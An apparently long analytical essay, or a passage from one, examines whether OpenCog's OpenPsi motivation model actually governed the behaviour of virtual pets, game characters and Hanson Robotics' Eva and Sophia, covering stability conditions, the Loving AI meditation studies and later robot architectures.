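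A real veto has to act before or after the blend. The agent could remove forbidden actions from the list of candidates, so that neither path can choose them. This would also suit the fast path, which exists because a user in crisis can't wait for a long calculation. A quick answer helps that user only if the agent has already excluded the disastrous ones.

### MetaMo's stability condition

MetaMo treats choice differently, by limiting how erratically an agent's motivation can change. For the dog, the joint state of goals and modulators, G × M, could be a list of four numbers: 0.7 for the energy goal, 0.4 for the company goal, 0.6 for arousal and 0.15 for the selection threshold. On each cycle the agent appraises its situation and then decides, and together these steps turn the old state x into a new state F(x).

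The stability condition, as Mikeda and Goertzel give it, compares two possible states x and y:

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y) + ε, with c below 1

d is the distance between two states, for example the largest difference in any of the numbers. Take two copies of an agent that receive the same messages but start 0.4 apart. If c is 0.8 and ε is 0, they can be at most 0.32 apart after one cycle, 0.26 after two and 0.04 after ten. Mathematicians call such a function a contraction. Any temporary disturbance to the agent's mood fades away.

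The extra term ε weakens this considerably. If c is 0.8 and ε is 0.05, the copies may stay 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 0.25 apart forever, and copies that start only 0.01 apart may drift to that distance. If c is 0.99 instead, the limit is 5, which is larger than any possible difference on a scale from 0 to 1. Even for the state, the condition keeps small differences small only if ε is small compared with 1 − c, and Mikeda and Goertzel give no values for ε or c.

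The last stage of each cycle, the *governor*, decides how far the state moves toward its new value. It covers this fraction of the distance:

α₀ × (1 − individuation) + β₀ × transcendence

With α₀ at 0.3 and β₀ at 0.2, an agent with an individuation of 0.8 and a transcendence of 0.1 covers 8% of the distance per cycle, while an agent with an individuation of 0.2 and a transcendence of 0.9 covers 42%. A stronger pull toward safety therefore makes the agent change more slowly.

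Slowing the changes doesn't make the system stable, though. Suppose the calculation of new values doubles any difference between two states, and the governor moves each state only 10% of the way to its new values. The difference can still grow by 10% per cycle, reaching almost seven times its original size after twenty cycles. The governor gives the developers more time to notice the instability, but removing it requires the underlying calculation to be a contraction.

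### Why smooth states don't give smooth choices

Suppose the two copies of the agent have converged until they are almost identical. One prefers comforting the user by 0.501 to 0.499, and the other prefers asking a question by the same margin. If each takes its preferred action, a difference of 0.002 has produced two different replies. The users then answer differently, so the copies no longer receive the same messages, and the condition no longer applies to the distance between them.

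No choice of constants can remove this jump. Two separate actions have no midpoint, so an agent that sometimes comforts and sometimes asks must switch at some point, and near that point a tiny change is enough to trigger the switch. A selection threshold moves the point and makes it harder to cross back, which reduces rapid switching back and forth, but each switch is just as abrupt.

The weighted draw from 2019 does better in this one respect. If the weight of eating rises from 0.63 to 0.64, the chance of eating rises from 66.3% to 66.7%, so two nearly identical dogs eat about equally often. On a given afternoon, one may still eat while the other runs to its owner.

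The 2026 score makes the problem worse near zero. Suppose a goal has two considerations, one at 1 and the other at 0, so their geometric mean is 0. If the second rises to 0.01, the mean rises to 0.1, a change ten times as large. If it rises only to 0.0001, the mean rises to 0.01, a change a hundred times as large. The amplification grows without limit as the change shrinks. A contraction needs a limit on this amplification, which would have to come from another part of the cycle or from a small minimum value for every consideration.

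Mikeda and Goertzel acknowledge that they have not yet completed the mathematical connection between their scoring rule and MetaMo's guarantee. They have also enlarged the state that such a proof must cover, which now includes the agent's needs and its models of the world, itself and the user. The proof would first need a definition of the distance between two models of a user, such as "this user is grieving" and "this user is tired". That distance is much less obvious than the difference between two urges, which can be found by subtraction.

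## Virtual pets and game characters

OpenCog's developers put dogs into virtual worlds a few years before they had OpenPsi. The dogs could learn to fetch a ball and had personalities and moods, so they are easy to mistake for OpenPsi agents. Later game characters, including a virtual robot in a world modeled on Minecraft, did run OpenPsi, but it is hard to tell how much OpenPsi affected their behavior.

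### Dogs that learned tricks

By 2008 Novamente had a prototype dog in Second Life, an online virtual world. It learned through imitation, reinforcement and correction to fetch and deliver objects, go to a chosen place and perform dances. It stored each trick as a procedure, a small program it could run again.

In the prototype, a dog's knowledge of how to fetch was separate from its reasons to fetch, which came from rules about personality, emotion and action that programmers had written by hand. Each dog had fixed numbers for traits such as aggressiveness, curiosity and fearfulness, and a changing number for each emotion in the scheme of Ortony, Clore and Collins. These emotions included anger, for which a Psi agent has no variable.

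The table puts five of the rules for aggressive dogs into words.

| If an aggressive dog ... | it will probably ... | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| is angry at someone | bark at them | very high |
| is angry at someone | nip them | middle |
| is neither happy nor angry | become bored | high |
| is bored | become angry | low |
| is angry and barks | become happy | high |

Some of these rules select actions and others change emotions, so they can form chains. An aggressive dog with nothing to do may get bored, become slightly angry and then cheer itself up by barking.

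The dog could also have an emotion as its goal. If the goal was happiness, the program searched for actions that led to happiness directly or through one intermediate step, and estimated how likely each was to work in the current situation. For an angry, aggressive dog, barking was a good candidate. This method resembles a context-action-goal rule, except that the goal is an emotion, where OpenPsi would use the satisfaction of a demand.

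Multiplying the values of a rule's conditions together puts rules with many conditions at a disadvantage. A rule with one condition at 0.8 scores 0.8, but a rule with four conditions at 0.8 scores only 0.41, so the more specific rule would rarely run. The developers rescaled the values to compensate. The 2026 score for conversational agents uses a geometric mean to address the same problem.

Digital Trends' *AIs May Call Virtual Worlds Home* reported that Novamente's planned pets would have predefined goals such as food, exercise, novelty, rewards from their owners and avoiding danger. Most of these would fit among OpenPsi's demands, but the pets' moods and personalities came from different mechanisms than OpenPsi's.

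### Five dogs, two situations

Novamente's developers tried the rules on five dogs with different personality settings. In one situation an avatar attacked the dog, and in the other a new object, such as a stick or ball, appeared nearby. A dash means they gave no example for that combination.

| Dog | Personality | When attacked | When a new object appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diablo | aggressive | bites back at once | – |
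| Maxie | curious and fearless | runs away, then bites back after a second attack | leaves its owner to investigate |
| Bob | fearful | runs away both times | – |
| Princess | fearful and curious | – | investigates only once its owner walks near the object |
| Sleepy | very calm | – | ignores it, even when the owner throws it |

The demonstration was small but sensibly designed. The situation stayed the same while the personality changed, so a difference in behavior probably came from the personality numbers. Princess is the most interesting case because its behavior showed both fear and curiosity, and neither trait alone would explain why it waited for its owner.

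Maxie's behavior is harder to explain, because a fearless dog should not run from the first attack. Either the other rules outweighed its lack of fear or the settings didn't do quite what their names suggested. The developers would have needed to repeat each situation several times to find out whether Maxie always ran first. They regarded the planned commercial release as the real test and wanted to design more objective measures of the dogs' behavior and emotions.

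The demonstration showed that a few numbers could be enough to make the pets recognizably different, which is most of what a buyer would care about. It couldn't show that the dogs had discovered how to behave, since people had written the rules.

### The PetBrain came before OpenPsi

*A General Intelligence Oriented Architecture for Embodied Natural Language Processing*, by Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues, describes the PetBrain, a version of the dog's controller that ran on OpenCog. It used the 2008 personality and emotion model and controlled a dog in two other virtual worlds, Multiverse and RealXTend.

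The PetBrain almost certainly contained no OpenPsi code. Goertzel and colleagues call its motivational architecture "overly specialized" for a virtual dog and write that they intend to replace it with one based on MicroPsi. OpenPsi, which fits that description, was first published in 2011. The PetBrain's developers had also not yet connected it to OpenCog's attention system or to PLN, both of which the later designs relied on.

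Many of the PetBrain's most impressive abilities had little to do with motivation. Suppose someone tells the dog, "From here I can see a tree and a ball," and then, "Grab it." A simple method for interpreting pronouns would take "it" to mean the tree, but the PetBrain uses the fact that a dog can't grab a tree, so the dog gets the ball. This shows how knowledge of the world helps with language, but the dog has its goal only because somebody gave it an order, and it would fetch the ball whether or not it wanted company.

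The dog could also answer simple questions about its own feelings, such as happiness and fear. For a yes-or-no question, the PetBrain searched its memory for a matching statement and answered "yes" if it found one and "no" otherwise. A "no" to the question "Are you afraid?" could therefore mean that the dog was calm or that the PetBrain had no record of its fear. The dog could answer "I don't know" to other kinds of question, and that would also have been the better reply to a yes-or-no question when the PetBrain found no match.

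### A virtual robot in a world of blocks

The next project gave OpenCog an animated agent in the Minecraft-like world. Its developers mainly wanted to test "cognitive synergy", Goertzel's hypothesis that learning methods tied to different kinds of memory work better together than separately. Such a world also suits OpenPsi, because an agent can run short of something, meet a danger or find something new without a person talking to it.

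Cai and colleagues concluded from their 2012 simulations that emotions could emerge from an agent's interaction with its environment. In their 2013 paper, they put a virtual robot through three scenarios and judged that its emotions "fit quite well" with the circumstances. The papers' abstracts don't describe the scenarios, list the robot's demands and actions, or give any curves or numbers, so a reader can't tell from them whether a good fit meant a close match to a prediction or a plausible-looking graph.

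The difference matters because some of the fit follows from how the model defines emotions. If damage raises arousal and a programmer has labeled high arousal with an unpleasant tone as fear, a robot under attack will count as afraid. Seeing this in a simulation is a useful check that the code works. It would be more surprising if the robot showed a suitable emotion in a situation nobody had in mind when writing the formulas.

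Human raters could make the judgment more independent. An experimenter could give the three emotion curves, without labels, to raters who don't know the formulas and ask them to match each curve to its scenario. There are six possible pairings, so a rater who guessed would get all three right one time in six. Two raters guessing separately would both succeed one time in 36, so the test would need several raters or more scenarios. Neither abstract mentions human raters.

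### Lewis's three phases

Both papers also examine how the agent's emotions change over time, using a theory by the developmental psychologist Marc Lewis. Lewis (2005), in *Bridging emotion theory and neurobiology through dynamic systems modeling*, treats an emotional episode as a pattern that emerges when simpler processes influence each other. A person's evaluation of an event changes their feelings, which then change how they evaluate what comes next.

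Lewis divides an episode into phases. If someone hears a noise downstairs at night, the noise is the *trigger* that disturbs their previous state. During *self-amplification*, their unease makes them listen harder, and the creaks of the house start to sound like footsteps, which makes them more afraid. During *self-stabilization*, the process settles. The person lies still, convinced there is a burglar, and their fear and their interpretation sustain each other. Over many such episodes, these temporary states can become lasting traits, such as a tendency to be anxious.

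Psi theory could produce something similar. Suppose the robot meets an unfamiliar creature. Its certainty drops, its urge for certainty grows, and its arousal rises. High arousal lowers the resolution level, so the robot notices less detail and gets more surprises, which lower its certainty again and reinforce the loop. But uncertainty also raises the securing rate, so the robot checks its surroundings more often. If the checks make events more predictable, its certainty recovers and the loop slows down. Fear grows or fades depending on which effect is stronger.

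In 2012 Cai and colleagues reported "hints" of Lewis's phases in the agent's emotions. In their 2013 abstract, they reported "evidences" of the phases. The stronger word may reflect better results, but the abstract includes no measurement of any improvement.

The shape of an emotion curve is weak evidence for the theory, because a curve can rise and level off without any self-amplification. In the following invented example, a monster startles two robots, giving each a fear of 0.05. The first robot's fear feeds on itself, growing on each step by

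0.8 × fear × (1 − fear)

The second robot has no such loop, and its fear just tracks how close the monster is. The monster creeps forward, charges and stops beside the robot. These movements happen to give the second robot the same fear curve as the first.

| Step | Fear that feeds on itself | Copied fear, monster keeps coming | Copied fear, monster halts at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
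| 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.26 |

A graph of the first two columns would appear to show a trigger, amplification and stabilization in both robots. The experimenter can tell the robots apart by halting the monster at step 3, because the first robot's fear still climbs to 0.98 while the second's stays at 0.26.

One could also leave the monster alone and cut the loop inside the robot, for example by fixing the robot's resolution level. If the robot's fear then grew much less, the loop had been amplifying it. Either experiment would be easy in a simulation, where the experimenter can stop the monster, save the robot's state and run the same moment twice. People are much harder to test this way, so running these experiments on a computer model could be quite useful to Lewis's theory.

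### Did the emotions change what the robot did?

An emotion displayed at the right time may still have no effect on behavior. For example, two copies of the virtual robot could calculate the same modulators and display the resulting emotion, but only the first uses the modulators when it plans and acts. A fixed script chooses the second robot's actions. When a monster attacks, both robots show the same fear, at least until their actions lead them into different situations. Someone who checks only whether the emotions fit the scenario would give both robots a perfect score.

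A suitable control for the 2013 study would be the same robot with its modulators fixed at ordinary values. Its demands would still create urges, so it would look for food when its energy was low, but hunger would no longer make it hasty or single-minded. If it switched goals more often, planned for longer or missed fewer details than the original robot, that would show that the modulators affected behaviour. A second control could keep the modulators but have no demands, to test whether the robot still had any reason to act. Because urges drive arousal, this robot's arousal might also stay low.

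The comparison also needs repeated runs. If OpenPsi picks actions partly at random, as the rule selector did in 2019, one robot may find food only because it happened to turn left. If the full robot found food in seven of ten runs and the robot with fixed modulators found it in five, luck could easily explain the difference. Luck would be a much less likely explanation if the results were 70 and 50 out of 100.

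The two abstracts mention neither kind of control agent and no repeated runs. The studies' stated aim was to model how emotions arise and change, so it made sense to look at the emotions first. But the conclusion that the model is "quite promising" concerns emotion and does not show that OpenPsi makes game characters act better.

### ORIENT's alien characters

ORIENT, an educational game from the European eCIRCUS project, applied Psi theory to game characters in a different way from OpenPsi. Teenagers play a crew visiting a planet whose inhabitants, the Sprytes, have unfamiliar customs. The game is meant to teach players to understand people from other cultures.

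The Sprytes' minds combine Psi theory with FAtiMA, a program that generates emotions by appraisal, following the scheme of Ortony, Clore and Collins. In the original FAtiMA, an author had to specify how desirable events were for each character. The combined version can calculate this from five needs: energy, freedom from damage, affiliation, certainty and competence. A friendly greeting is therefore more desirable to a lonely Spryte than to a popular one, and the author doesn't have to write a separate reaction for each.

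The needs have a clearer function in this design than the emotion labels do in a simulation like the virtual robot's, because they affect both which goals a Spryte pursues and how it evaluates what happens to it. The design also keeps the advantage of appraisal, since a Spryte can be angry at the particular visitor who broke a custom.

The project tried the game on teenagers, whose reactions matter more for an educational game than the shape of an emotion curve does. But the players were responding to the whole game, including its story, invented culture and unusual controls such as a dance mat. A player who found the Sprytes believable might have been impressed by their needs, their animation or a well-written scene. To isolate Psi theory's contribution, the project would have to give one group the full Sprytes and another group Sprytes with the same story and animation but hand-written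 reactions.

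## Hanson Robotics' Eva and Sophia

OpenCog's developers worked at Hanson Robotics in Hong Kong on Eva, a robot head that could also run as an on-screen animation, and Sophia, a humanoid robot that received Saudi citizenship in 2017. The robots had to find people with a camera and a microphone, whereas a game engine stores the exact position of every character.

Hanson Robotics' control software, *HEAD*, combined face detection, motor control, an animated model of the robot and a behavior tree. A behavior tree is a branching set of conditions and actions that a program works through repeatedly. Eva's early tree, written in Python, made the robot look surprised when someone entered an empty room. During a conversation, Eva showed a random choice of happy, comprehending and engaged faces, and if nobody came, it yawned and went to sleep. OpenCog's developers wanted to run such behaviors in the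 Atomspace instead because they hoped the urges of Psi theory would eventually control the robot.

### What the robot perceived and remembered

OpenCog's *ros behavior scripting* describes the connection between the robots' senses and OpenCog. This connection was in daily use from 2015 to 2017 and passed on the position of each visible face, the names of any faces that outside software recognized, and the direction and loudness of sounds. The face tracker had trouble recognizing even familiar people.

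*World Models*, a draft commissioned by Hanson Robotics and dated 30 September 2016, is the closest technical record of what OpenCog did with this information. The Atomspace held a small model of the robot and its surroundings. The model recorded which faces the camera could see, whether the robot was asleep, awake or bored, whether it was talking or listening, whether the last remark it heard was friendly or negative, and when things had happened. "The room" meant only what the camera could see, so a person who stepped out of view counted as having left.

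The model included a "current emotional state", though according to the draft "current facial expression" would be a more accurate name. Anyone could tell the robot to look happy, and it would play the happy animation and record its state as happy. The draft describes no effect of this recorded expression on the robot's perception or planning. The record of friendly and negative remarks is a little closer to an emotion, since it at least involves an evaluation of something that happened.

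### From "turn to the left" to a moving head

When someone said "Turn to the left!", the prototype processed the sentence in five stages.

| Stage | What the software did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | found grammatical links between pairs of words | "turn" is a command, "to" belongs to "turn", and "left" is the object of "to" |
| Normalizing | compared the links with hand-written patterns | turn, left |
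| Translating | replaced the English words with robot commands | rotate the head toward a stored position on the left |
| Acting | started an animation | the head turns |
| Recording | updated the robot's model of itself | the robot is facing left |

The normalizing stage was necessary because people phrase the same command differently. "Look left" and "look to the left" have different grammar, so each needed its own pattern, but both patterns produced the same result. The developers had first tried to build the patterns on RelEx, another OpenCog language program, but found that it analyzed "Look up!" and "Look down!" very differently.

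The robot commands had a small grammar. One command rotated the head and another moved only the eyes, and each had to be followed by a direction. A third played a facial animation and took one of about fifteen expressions. This grammar resolved the ambiguity of "look", because "look left" only made sense as a movement and "look happy" only as an expression. More than a hundred English words mapped to these expressions, so a request for perplexity, puzzlement or confusion produced the same confused face. People had to enter this vocabulary by hand.

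A small, ad hoc rule engine ran all this. Whenever the language software detected a command, the engine applied every rule in turn. It left the resulting action at a marked place in the Atomspace, where a program called the action orchestrator was supposed to pick it up and decide whether to perform it. The orchestrator was unfinished, and in the prototype the robot performed every such action "without question".

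The recording stage had a related bug. The rules that updated the robot's model of itself ran at the same time as the rules that produced the action, without waiting for the orchestrator's decision. This did no harm as long as the robot carried out every command. But if the orchestrator had rejected a command to smile, the robot would have recorded a smile it hadn't made. The developers also wanted the robot to answer questions about itself, so it could then have wrongly told a visitor that it was smiling.

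### Where did OpenPsi come in?

The developers intended OpenPsi to replace the ad hoc engine. According to *World Models*, OpenPsi had the advantage of sorting rules by goal, so different sets of rules could apply as the importance of the goals changed. Suppose Alice is telling the robot about her day when Bob says, "Turn to the left!" The ad hoc engine turns the robot away from Alice in the middle of her sentence. With OpenPsi, obeying Bob would compete with attending to Alice, and the robot might keep looking at her.

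Yet the same draft states, in the present tense, that the decision about what to do next "is modulated by OpenPsi". Taken literally, this contradicts the account of a robot that always obeyed. The statement comes from the draft's explanation of the general design, while the account of the ad hoc engine comes from a review of the code that cites file names and line numbers. The review is better evidence of what ran in September 2016. The draft's section on OpenPsi is only a one-line outline.

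The statement may still have been true of the robot's behavior when nobody was giving it orders. The draft's notes define free will as reasoning that overrides "default behavior (as computed by psi-rules)", such as idling when there is something important to do. Another note proposes having the robot greet people it recognizes with a nod or a "hello", depending on OpenPsi, and separating the stored state more cleanly from the psi-rules. These notes, and the discussion that Vepstas started the same year, suggest that psi-rules were already handling some spontaneous behavior, while spoken commands bypassed them.

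Eighteen months later, the replacement seems not to have happened. In March 2018, Vepstas wrote in CICS-Oleg's thread that he still wanted to expand Eva's chat and movement prototype to find the "natural" places to connect OpenPsi, PLN and perhaps Ghost. The place of PLN and the general rule engine in the sequence from perception to speech and movement was still "a big unknown" to him. He wanted a version that worked from end to end, because building the prototype had already shown that a language component that looked suitable in theory divided up the information in the wrong way for a robot.

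### Ghost

OpenCog describes Ghost as a chatbot compatible with ChatScript, an existing language for writing dialogue, with additions for visual input and robot movement. An author writes what the robot should say or do in response to a remark or facial expression, and Ghost stores each entry as an OpenPsi rule. For example, an author might write "if the person says they are nervous, smile and offer to go slowly" and give this rule the goal of reassuring the person.

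Goals and urges let earlier parts of a conversation influence later choices. In an invented example, Sophia has two goals: leading a breathing exercise, with an urge of 0.8, and chatting, with an urge of 0.3. The person says they would rather talk, and the urge for the exercise drops to 0.2. Five minutes later, the person mentions that their shoulders are tense. One rule would respond by starting the exercise and another by asking about their day. Sophia would probably have started the exercise before the urge dropped, but now it is more likely to ask about their day.

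An ordinary chat script could do the same by storing "prefers to talk" and checking it before each exercise. But with thirty exercise rules, the author would have to add the check to each one. Lowering one urge is easier because it affects all thirty, and it also lets the author vary how reluctant the robot is. It doesn't give the robot anything new to say, and the result depends on how well the author assigned rules to goals.

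These goals also differ from the virtual dog's. Mossbridge, Mayet and colleagues explain in *Emotionally-Sensitive AI-driven Android Interactions Improve Social Welfare* that the goals in the dialogue Ghost ran for a meditation study were often to engage in different parts of the conversation. The dog looks for food because its energy has run down, whereas the person who designed the session gave Sophia the goal of leading an exercise, and the urge attached to that goal worked more like a priority in a script than like hunger.

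### Scripts, chat software and OpenCog on stage

In 2018 Goertzel described three systems that had controlled Sophia. The first replayed prepared material, mainly speeches and occasionally answers to interview questions fixed in advance. The second was a chatbot that chose from many reply templates, with limited understanding of context, and sometimes took a reply from the internet or generated one partly at random. The third was OpenCog, which was still mostly a research system.

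Most of Sophia's public appearances used the first two systems. Goertzel said that he and David Hanson, the company's founder, generally preferred not to use the prepared material, because they liked talking to Sophia in public without knowing what it would say next. But the chatbot can surprise the speaker as easily as OpenCog can, so a video of Sophia giving an apt answer is very weak evidence about OpenPsi unless the person showing it knows which system was running.

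OpenCog controlled Hanson's robots at a few events. At a conference on artificial general intelligence in 2016, Sophia held a conversation through OpenCog's dialogue system, using statistical models trained on the novels of Philip K. Dick. Another robot, Han, used PLN to draw simple logical conclusions. Goertzel called the logic trivial and the demonstration mainly an exercise in connecting the parts. He credited neither demonstration to OpenPsi. He wrote that, after years of work, OpenCog had become stable enough to control the robots in real time only in the preceding few months.

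Hanson Robotics describes its software more broadly, listing symbolic reasoning, a graph database of knowledge, deep learning and machine perception, and counting "goal-oriented reasoning" among its innovations. This list shows what the company had available, but not which parts it used at a given event. The company acknowledges that robots like Sophia "might simulate life" today, but it ultimately aspires to bring robots to life "quite literally".

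### The Loving AI study

The best-documented use of OpenPsi on Sophia is the Loving AI project, in which the robot guided people through meditation and other exercises. The project aimed to help people experience self-transcendence, a state in which they feel less absorbed in themselves and more loving toward others.

*Loving AI* (Goertzel, Mossbridge and colleagues, 2017) reports on a first pilot with ten people in Hong Kong. Each person talked with Sophia for 10 to 15 minutes, filled in questionnaires before and after, and wore a heart monitor. They reported more loving feelings and a better mood afterward, and their hearts beat more slowly. The pilot had no matched control group, so sitting still and relaxing for that long might have had the same effect.

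In the pilot's most striking session, a fault left Sophia silent for eight minutes when it should have continued its instructions after a pause. The evening before, the team had programmed it to copy people's blinks, so when the participant closed his eyes, Sophia closed its eyes too. An engineer saw them through the window in the door and hesitated to interrupt. The participant later said that he had had a transcendent experience. A clever choice of what to say next can't have caused it, because Sophia was silent. Eddie Monroe, who led the technical work, suspected that the experience might have been less profound if Sophia had worked properly.

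Mossbridge and colleagues later reported two larger experiments. The first took place at the same university in 2017 and probably included the ten people from the pilot. The abstract lists 35 participants for the second experiment, but the methods section lists 36. In the table, p is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if the conversation had no effect.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
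|---|---|---|
| Time and place | 2017, Hong Kong | June 2018, California |
| Participants | 26 | 35 or 36 |
| Conversation partner | Sophia | Sophia, an avatar with a face and voice, or a voice alone |
| Length | 15 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Dialogue software | ChatScript | OpenPsi and Ghost |
| Loving feelings | rose (p < 0.002) | rose (p < 0.05) |
| Unconditional love | rose (p < 0.02) | rose (p < 0.008) |
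| Pleasant mood | rose (p < 0.005) | no significant change |
| Arousal | no significant change | no significant change |

OpenPsi played at most a small part in the first experiment. The 2017 report on the pilot mentions a new OpenCog model of motivation and emotion, which extended OpenPsi with ideas from Scherer's appraisal theory. But the report says that only some of the new work went into the pilot, and it lists fuller integration of the motivation and emotion framework as a task for the following six months. Mossbridge and colleagues attribute Sophia's words and emotional responses in the first experiment to a dialogue engine based on ChatScript. Goertzel likewise called the pilot's software a relatively simple chatbot script.

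In the second experiment, OpenPsi did direct the conversation. It changed the weight of different parts of the dialogue according to what participants said about their willingness to do the exercises, so a hesitant participant could get a different session from an eager one. The wording was mostly not new. OpenCog's *loving-ai-ghost* (2018), a collection of scripts from the month before the experiment, is a port of the project's earlier ChatScript dialogues. Goertzel said this was not a very sophisticated use of OpenCog, but it let the team combine perception, action and language more flexibly than before.

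Sophia's emotional expressions largely mirrored those of the person sitting opposite. A neural network classified the participant's face as happy, sad, angry, afraid, disgusted, surprised or neutral, with about 63% accuracy in its developers' tests. Ghost then chose a matching prepared expression, which Sophia displayed about two seconds later. Sophia looked sad when the participant did, regardless of the state of its own goals. This mirroring may be a good way to make people feel understood, but it doesn't need OpenPsi's modulators.

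The experiments can't show whether OpenPsi helped, because every group in the second one used it. Comparing the second experiment with the first can't show this either, because the place, participants, session length and emotion detection all changed along with the dialogue software. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that OpenPsi increased loving feelings. These feelings rose in the first experiment, when ChatScript ran the dialogue. In the second, they stayed flat among people who heard only the voice, although OpenPsi was directing that conversation too.

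The voice-only result suggests that a visible, responsive face mattered more than the method of choosing sentences. This is tentative, because an even split would put only twelve people in each group, and Mossbridge and colleagues report no direct test of the difference between the groups. They argue that the better results with a face make it less likely that participants gave the answers the experimenters hoped for. But people may expect more from an impressive robot than from a blank laptop screen, and report their feelings accordingly. The team could have isolated OpenPsi's contribution by giving half the participants the same Sophia and the same scripts with every urge held constant.

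### Measuring Sophia's attention

Another experiment recorded OpenCog's internal activity while Sophia led part of a meditation session. Iklé, Goertzel and colleagues (2018), in *Using Tononi Phi to Measure Consciousness of a Cognitive System While Reading*, used the same control code as a Loving AI trial in California that year. They wanted to estimate Phi, a measure of how far a system's parts carry information jointly and not just separately. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed Phi as a measure of consciousness, but some of the team preferred to treat it as an estimate of one property among many.

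They logged the short-term importance of the atoms that had OpenCog's attention. Thousands of atoms held its attention, most of them only briefly, so the team used a statistical method to condense the records into three signals and calculated Phi from those. Phi was higher while Sophia and the person were talking than while Sophia watched the person meditate or breathe deeply.

The pattern makes sense, but a simple mechanism could explain it. In the team's other experiment, OpenCog read short articles about insects and poisons, and each word gave extra importance to the atom that represented it. If spoken words had the same effect, the signals would fluctuate more during conversation and less during silence. Playing Sophia a jumble of unrelated words would help test this. If Phi rose just as much, it would be tracking the amount of speech.

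The experiment is useful for understanding OpenPsi mainly because it confirms that short-term importance, one of the numbers later used to weight rules, was changing while Ghost ran. But Iklé and colleagues don't report whether those changes affected which reply Sophia chose.

### Sentience Quest

Hanson's more recent plans also give Sophia drives, but with different software. *Sentience Quest* (Hanson, Varcoe and colleagues, 2025) proposes an architecture for robots with motives, emotions and a continuing life story. Its emotional, physiological and interest drivers are programs that monitor the robot's inputs and generate goals. A scheduler decides which goal comes first. If the robot's battery ran low, for example, a physiological driver could generate the goal of recharging, and the scheduler would decide whether that came before finishing a conversation.

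This closely resembles the step from demands to goals in OpenPsi, and the emotional states in Sentience Quest also act as "global modulators" of perception, learning and decisions. But the paper never mentions OpenPsi, and OpenCog appears only in the title of a work in its references. The robot stores its goals and experiences in two commercial databases, MongoDB and Neo4j, whereas OpenPsi would use the Atomspace. A separate rules engine handles reflexes and basic emotional reactions, while large language models handle much of the slower reasoning. This evidence suggests that Sentience Quest shares some ideas with OpenPsi but does not use it.

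The two designs also calculate emotion differently. In OpenPsi's design, a programmer could trace high arousal back to, say, a lack of energy. In Sentience Quest, a language model interprets the situation and updates the emotional values. It can probably recognize far more kinds of situation than a programmer could write formulas for, including sarcasm or an awkward silence. But nobody can work out from a few stored numbers why the robot became anxious, or be sure that the same event would make it anxious again.

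The paper's abstract describes early results as promising and mentions a driver-based system "generating self-motivated actions". Hanson and colleagues describe tests they would use, such as whether the robot can pursue its own goals for long periods, but give no scores, logs or examples of an action that a driver caused. They cite the measurement of Phi and attribute it to an android modeled on Philip K. Dick. But Iklé and colleagues describe the robot as Sophia, running OpenCog and Ghost, so the measurement is not evidence about the new drivers.

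## Did OpenPsi govern what these systems did?

Cai and colleagues write that their model, OpenPsi, controlled a virtual robot, but "control" could mean anything from picking the robot's facial expression to choosing its goals.

### Four degrees of influence

At the weakest degree of control, OpenPsi only displays a state. The dog's ears droop when its energy is low, but its other actions stay the same. Goertzel and colleagues make a similar distinction in their 2017 report on the Loving AI pilot. A Hanson robot can express an emotion through its animations and tone of voice, or it can "experience" one, by which they mean that emotional factors change how OpenCog thinks and selects actions.

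OpenPsi has slightly more influence if it breaks ties between actions with close scores. Suppose a script scores a dog's options, giving eating 5 and approaching its owner 3, and an urge can add at most 1 to either score. The dog will eat no matter how lonely it is. If the scores are 5 and 4.5, the urges can determine which action it takes.

The next degree is *choosing among prepared actions*. People wrote every action on the list, but the urges regularly determine which one runs. In the weighted draw, for example, doubling the dog's urge for company raised its chance of approaching its owner from 34% to just over 50%.

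The strongest degree is *originating goals or plans* that nobody wrote. Even in OpenCog's most ambitious designs this is limited, because people supply the system's basic drives at the start. Goertzel thinks a system may eventually modify those drives, and arguably should. Until then, only the goals and plans it builds on them can be original. ROCCA did assemble its own plan for reaching a diamond, but its designers had left out urges and modulators, so we can learn little about OpenPsi's psychology from its success.

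### An argument in three premises

To conclude that OpenPsi governed what an agent did, one needs three premises:

1. *Input:* OpenPsi's values fed into the choice of action.
2. *Difference:* other values would have led to other choices.
3. *Share:* scripts and direct commands did not settle most of what the agent did.

Reading the code can confirm the input premise, but a value can enter a calculation without affecting the result. Suppose two chat rules with strengths of 0.8 and 0.6 fit a remark, and both serve a chat goal with an urge of 0.5. If the selector multiplies strength by urge, the weights are 0.40 and 0.30, so the first reply has a 57% chance of running. If the urge doubles to 1, the weights become 0.80 and 0.60, but the chance is still 57%, because the urge cancels out whenever all the applicable rules serve the same goal.

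When a rule with a different goal also applies, the urge affects whether the robot chats, but still not what it says. If greeting a newcomer has a weight of 0.30, for example, the robot chats 70% of the time with the lower urge and 82% with the higher one.

The share premise is harder to state precisely, because "most" depends on what is counted. If the dog chooses to eat and then takes forty steps to the bowl, its urges determine one decision and a path-finding program determines forty movements. Counting decisions seems fairer, since we don't expect a person's hunger to govern each footstep.

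How an action was selected also matters, not just who wrote it. An author wrote all of Sophia's lines in Ghost. Their use is still evidence that OpenPsi governed Sophia's behavior if the urges determined which line came next, but not if the script also fixed the order of the lines.

### Game characters

OpenPsi probably governed what the virtual robot did in the Minecraft-like world. In their 2012 abstract, Cai and colleagues, who built the model, refer to agents that it controlled. The abstracts don't explain which values affected which decisions.

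The difference premise is plausible for the same robot, though this is an inference from its design. If the robot ate to satisfy an urge for energy, removing the urge should have stopped it from eating. But the published evaluation examined whether the robot's emotions suited its circumstances, and a robot can pass that test just by displaying suitable emotions.

The share premise seems more plausible for game characters than for robots. In a game world, there is no audience expecting a speech and no event organizer who wants to approve the lines beforehand, and neither abstract mentions a user giving the robot orders. OpenPsi most likely chose among actions that programmers had prepared. I would be surprised if it did much less, but the abstracts don't rule that out.

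### Robots

Whether OpenPsi governed what the robots did depends on which program was running. In September 2016, Eva's prototype carried out every spoken command through a separate rule engine, so OpenPsi had no input into those actions. OpenPsi probably influenced what Eva did when nobody was giving it commands, but a fixed condition could still overrule it. For example, the draft *World Models* includes the idea that Eva should not get sleepy while anyone is visible. If a programmer wrote this as an absolute rule, a demand for rest would have no effect while Eva could see someone.

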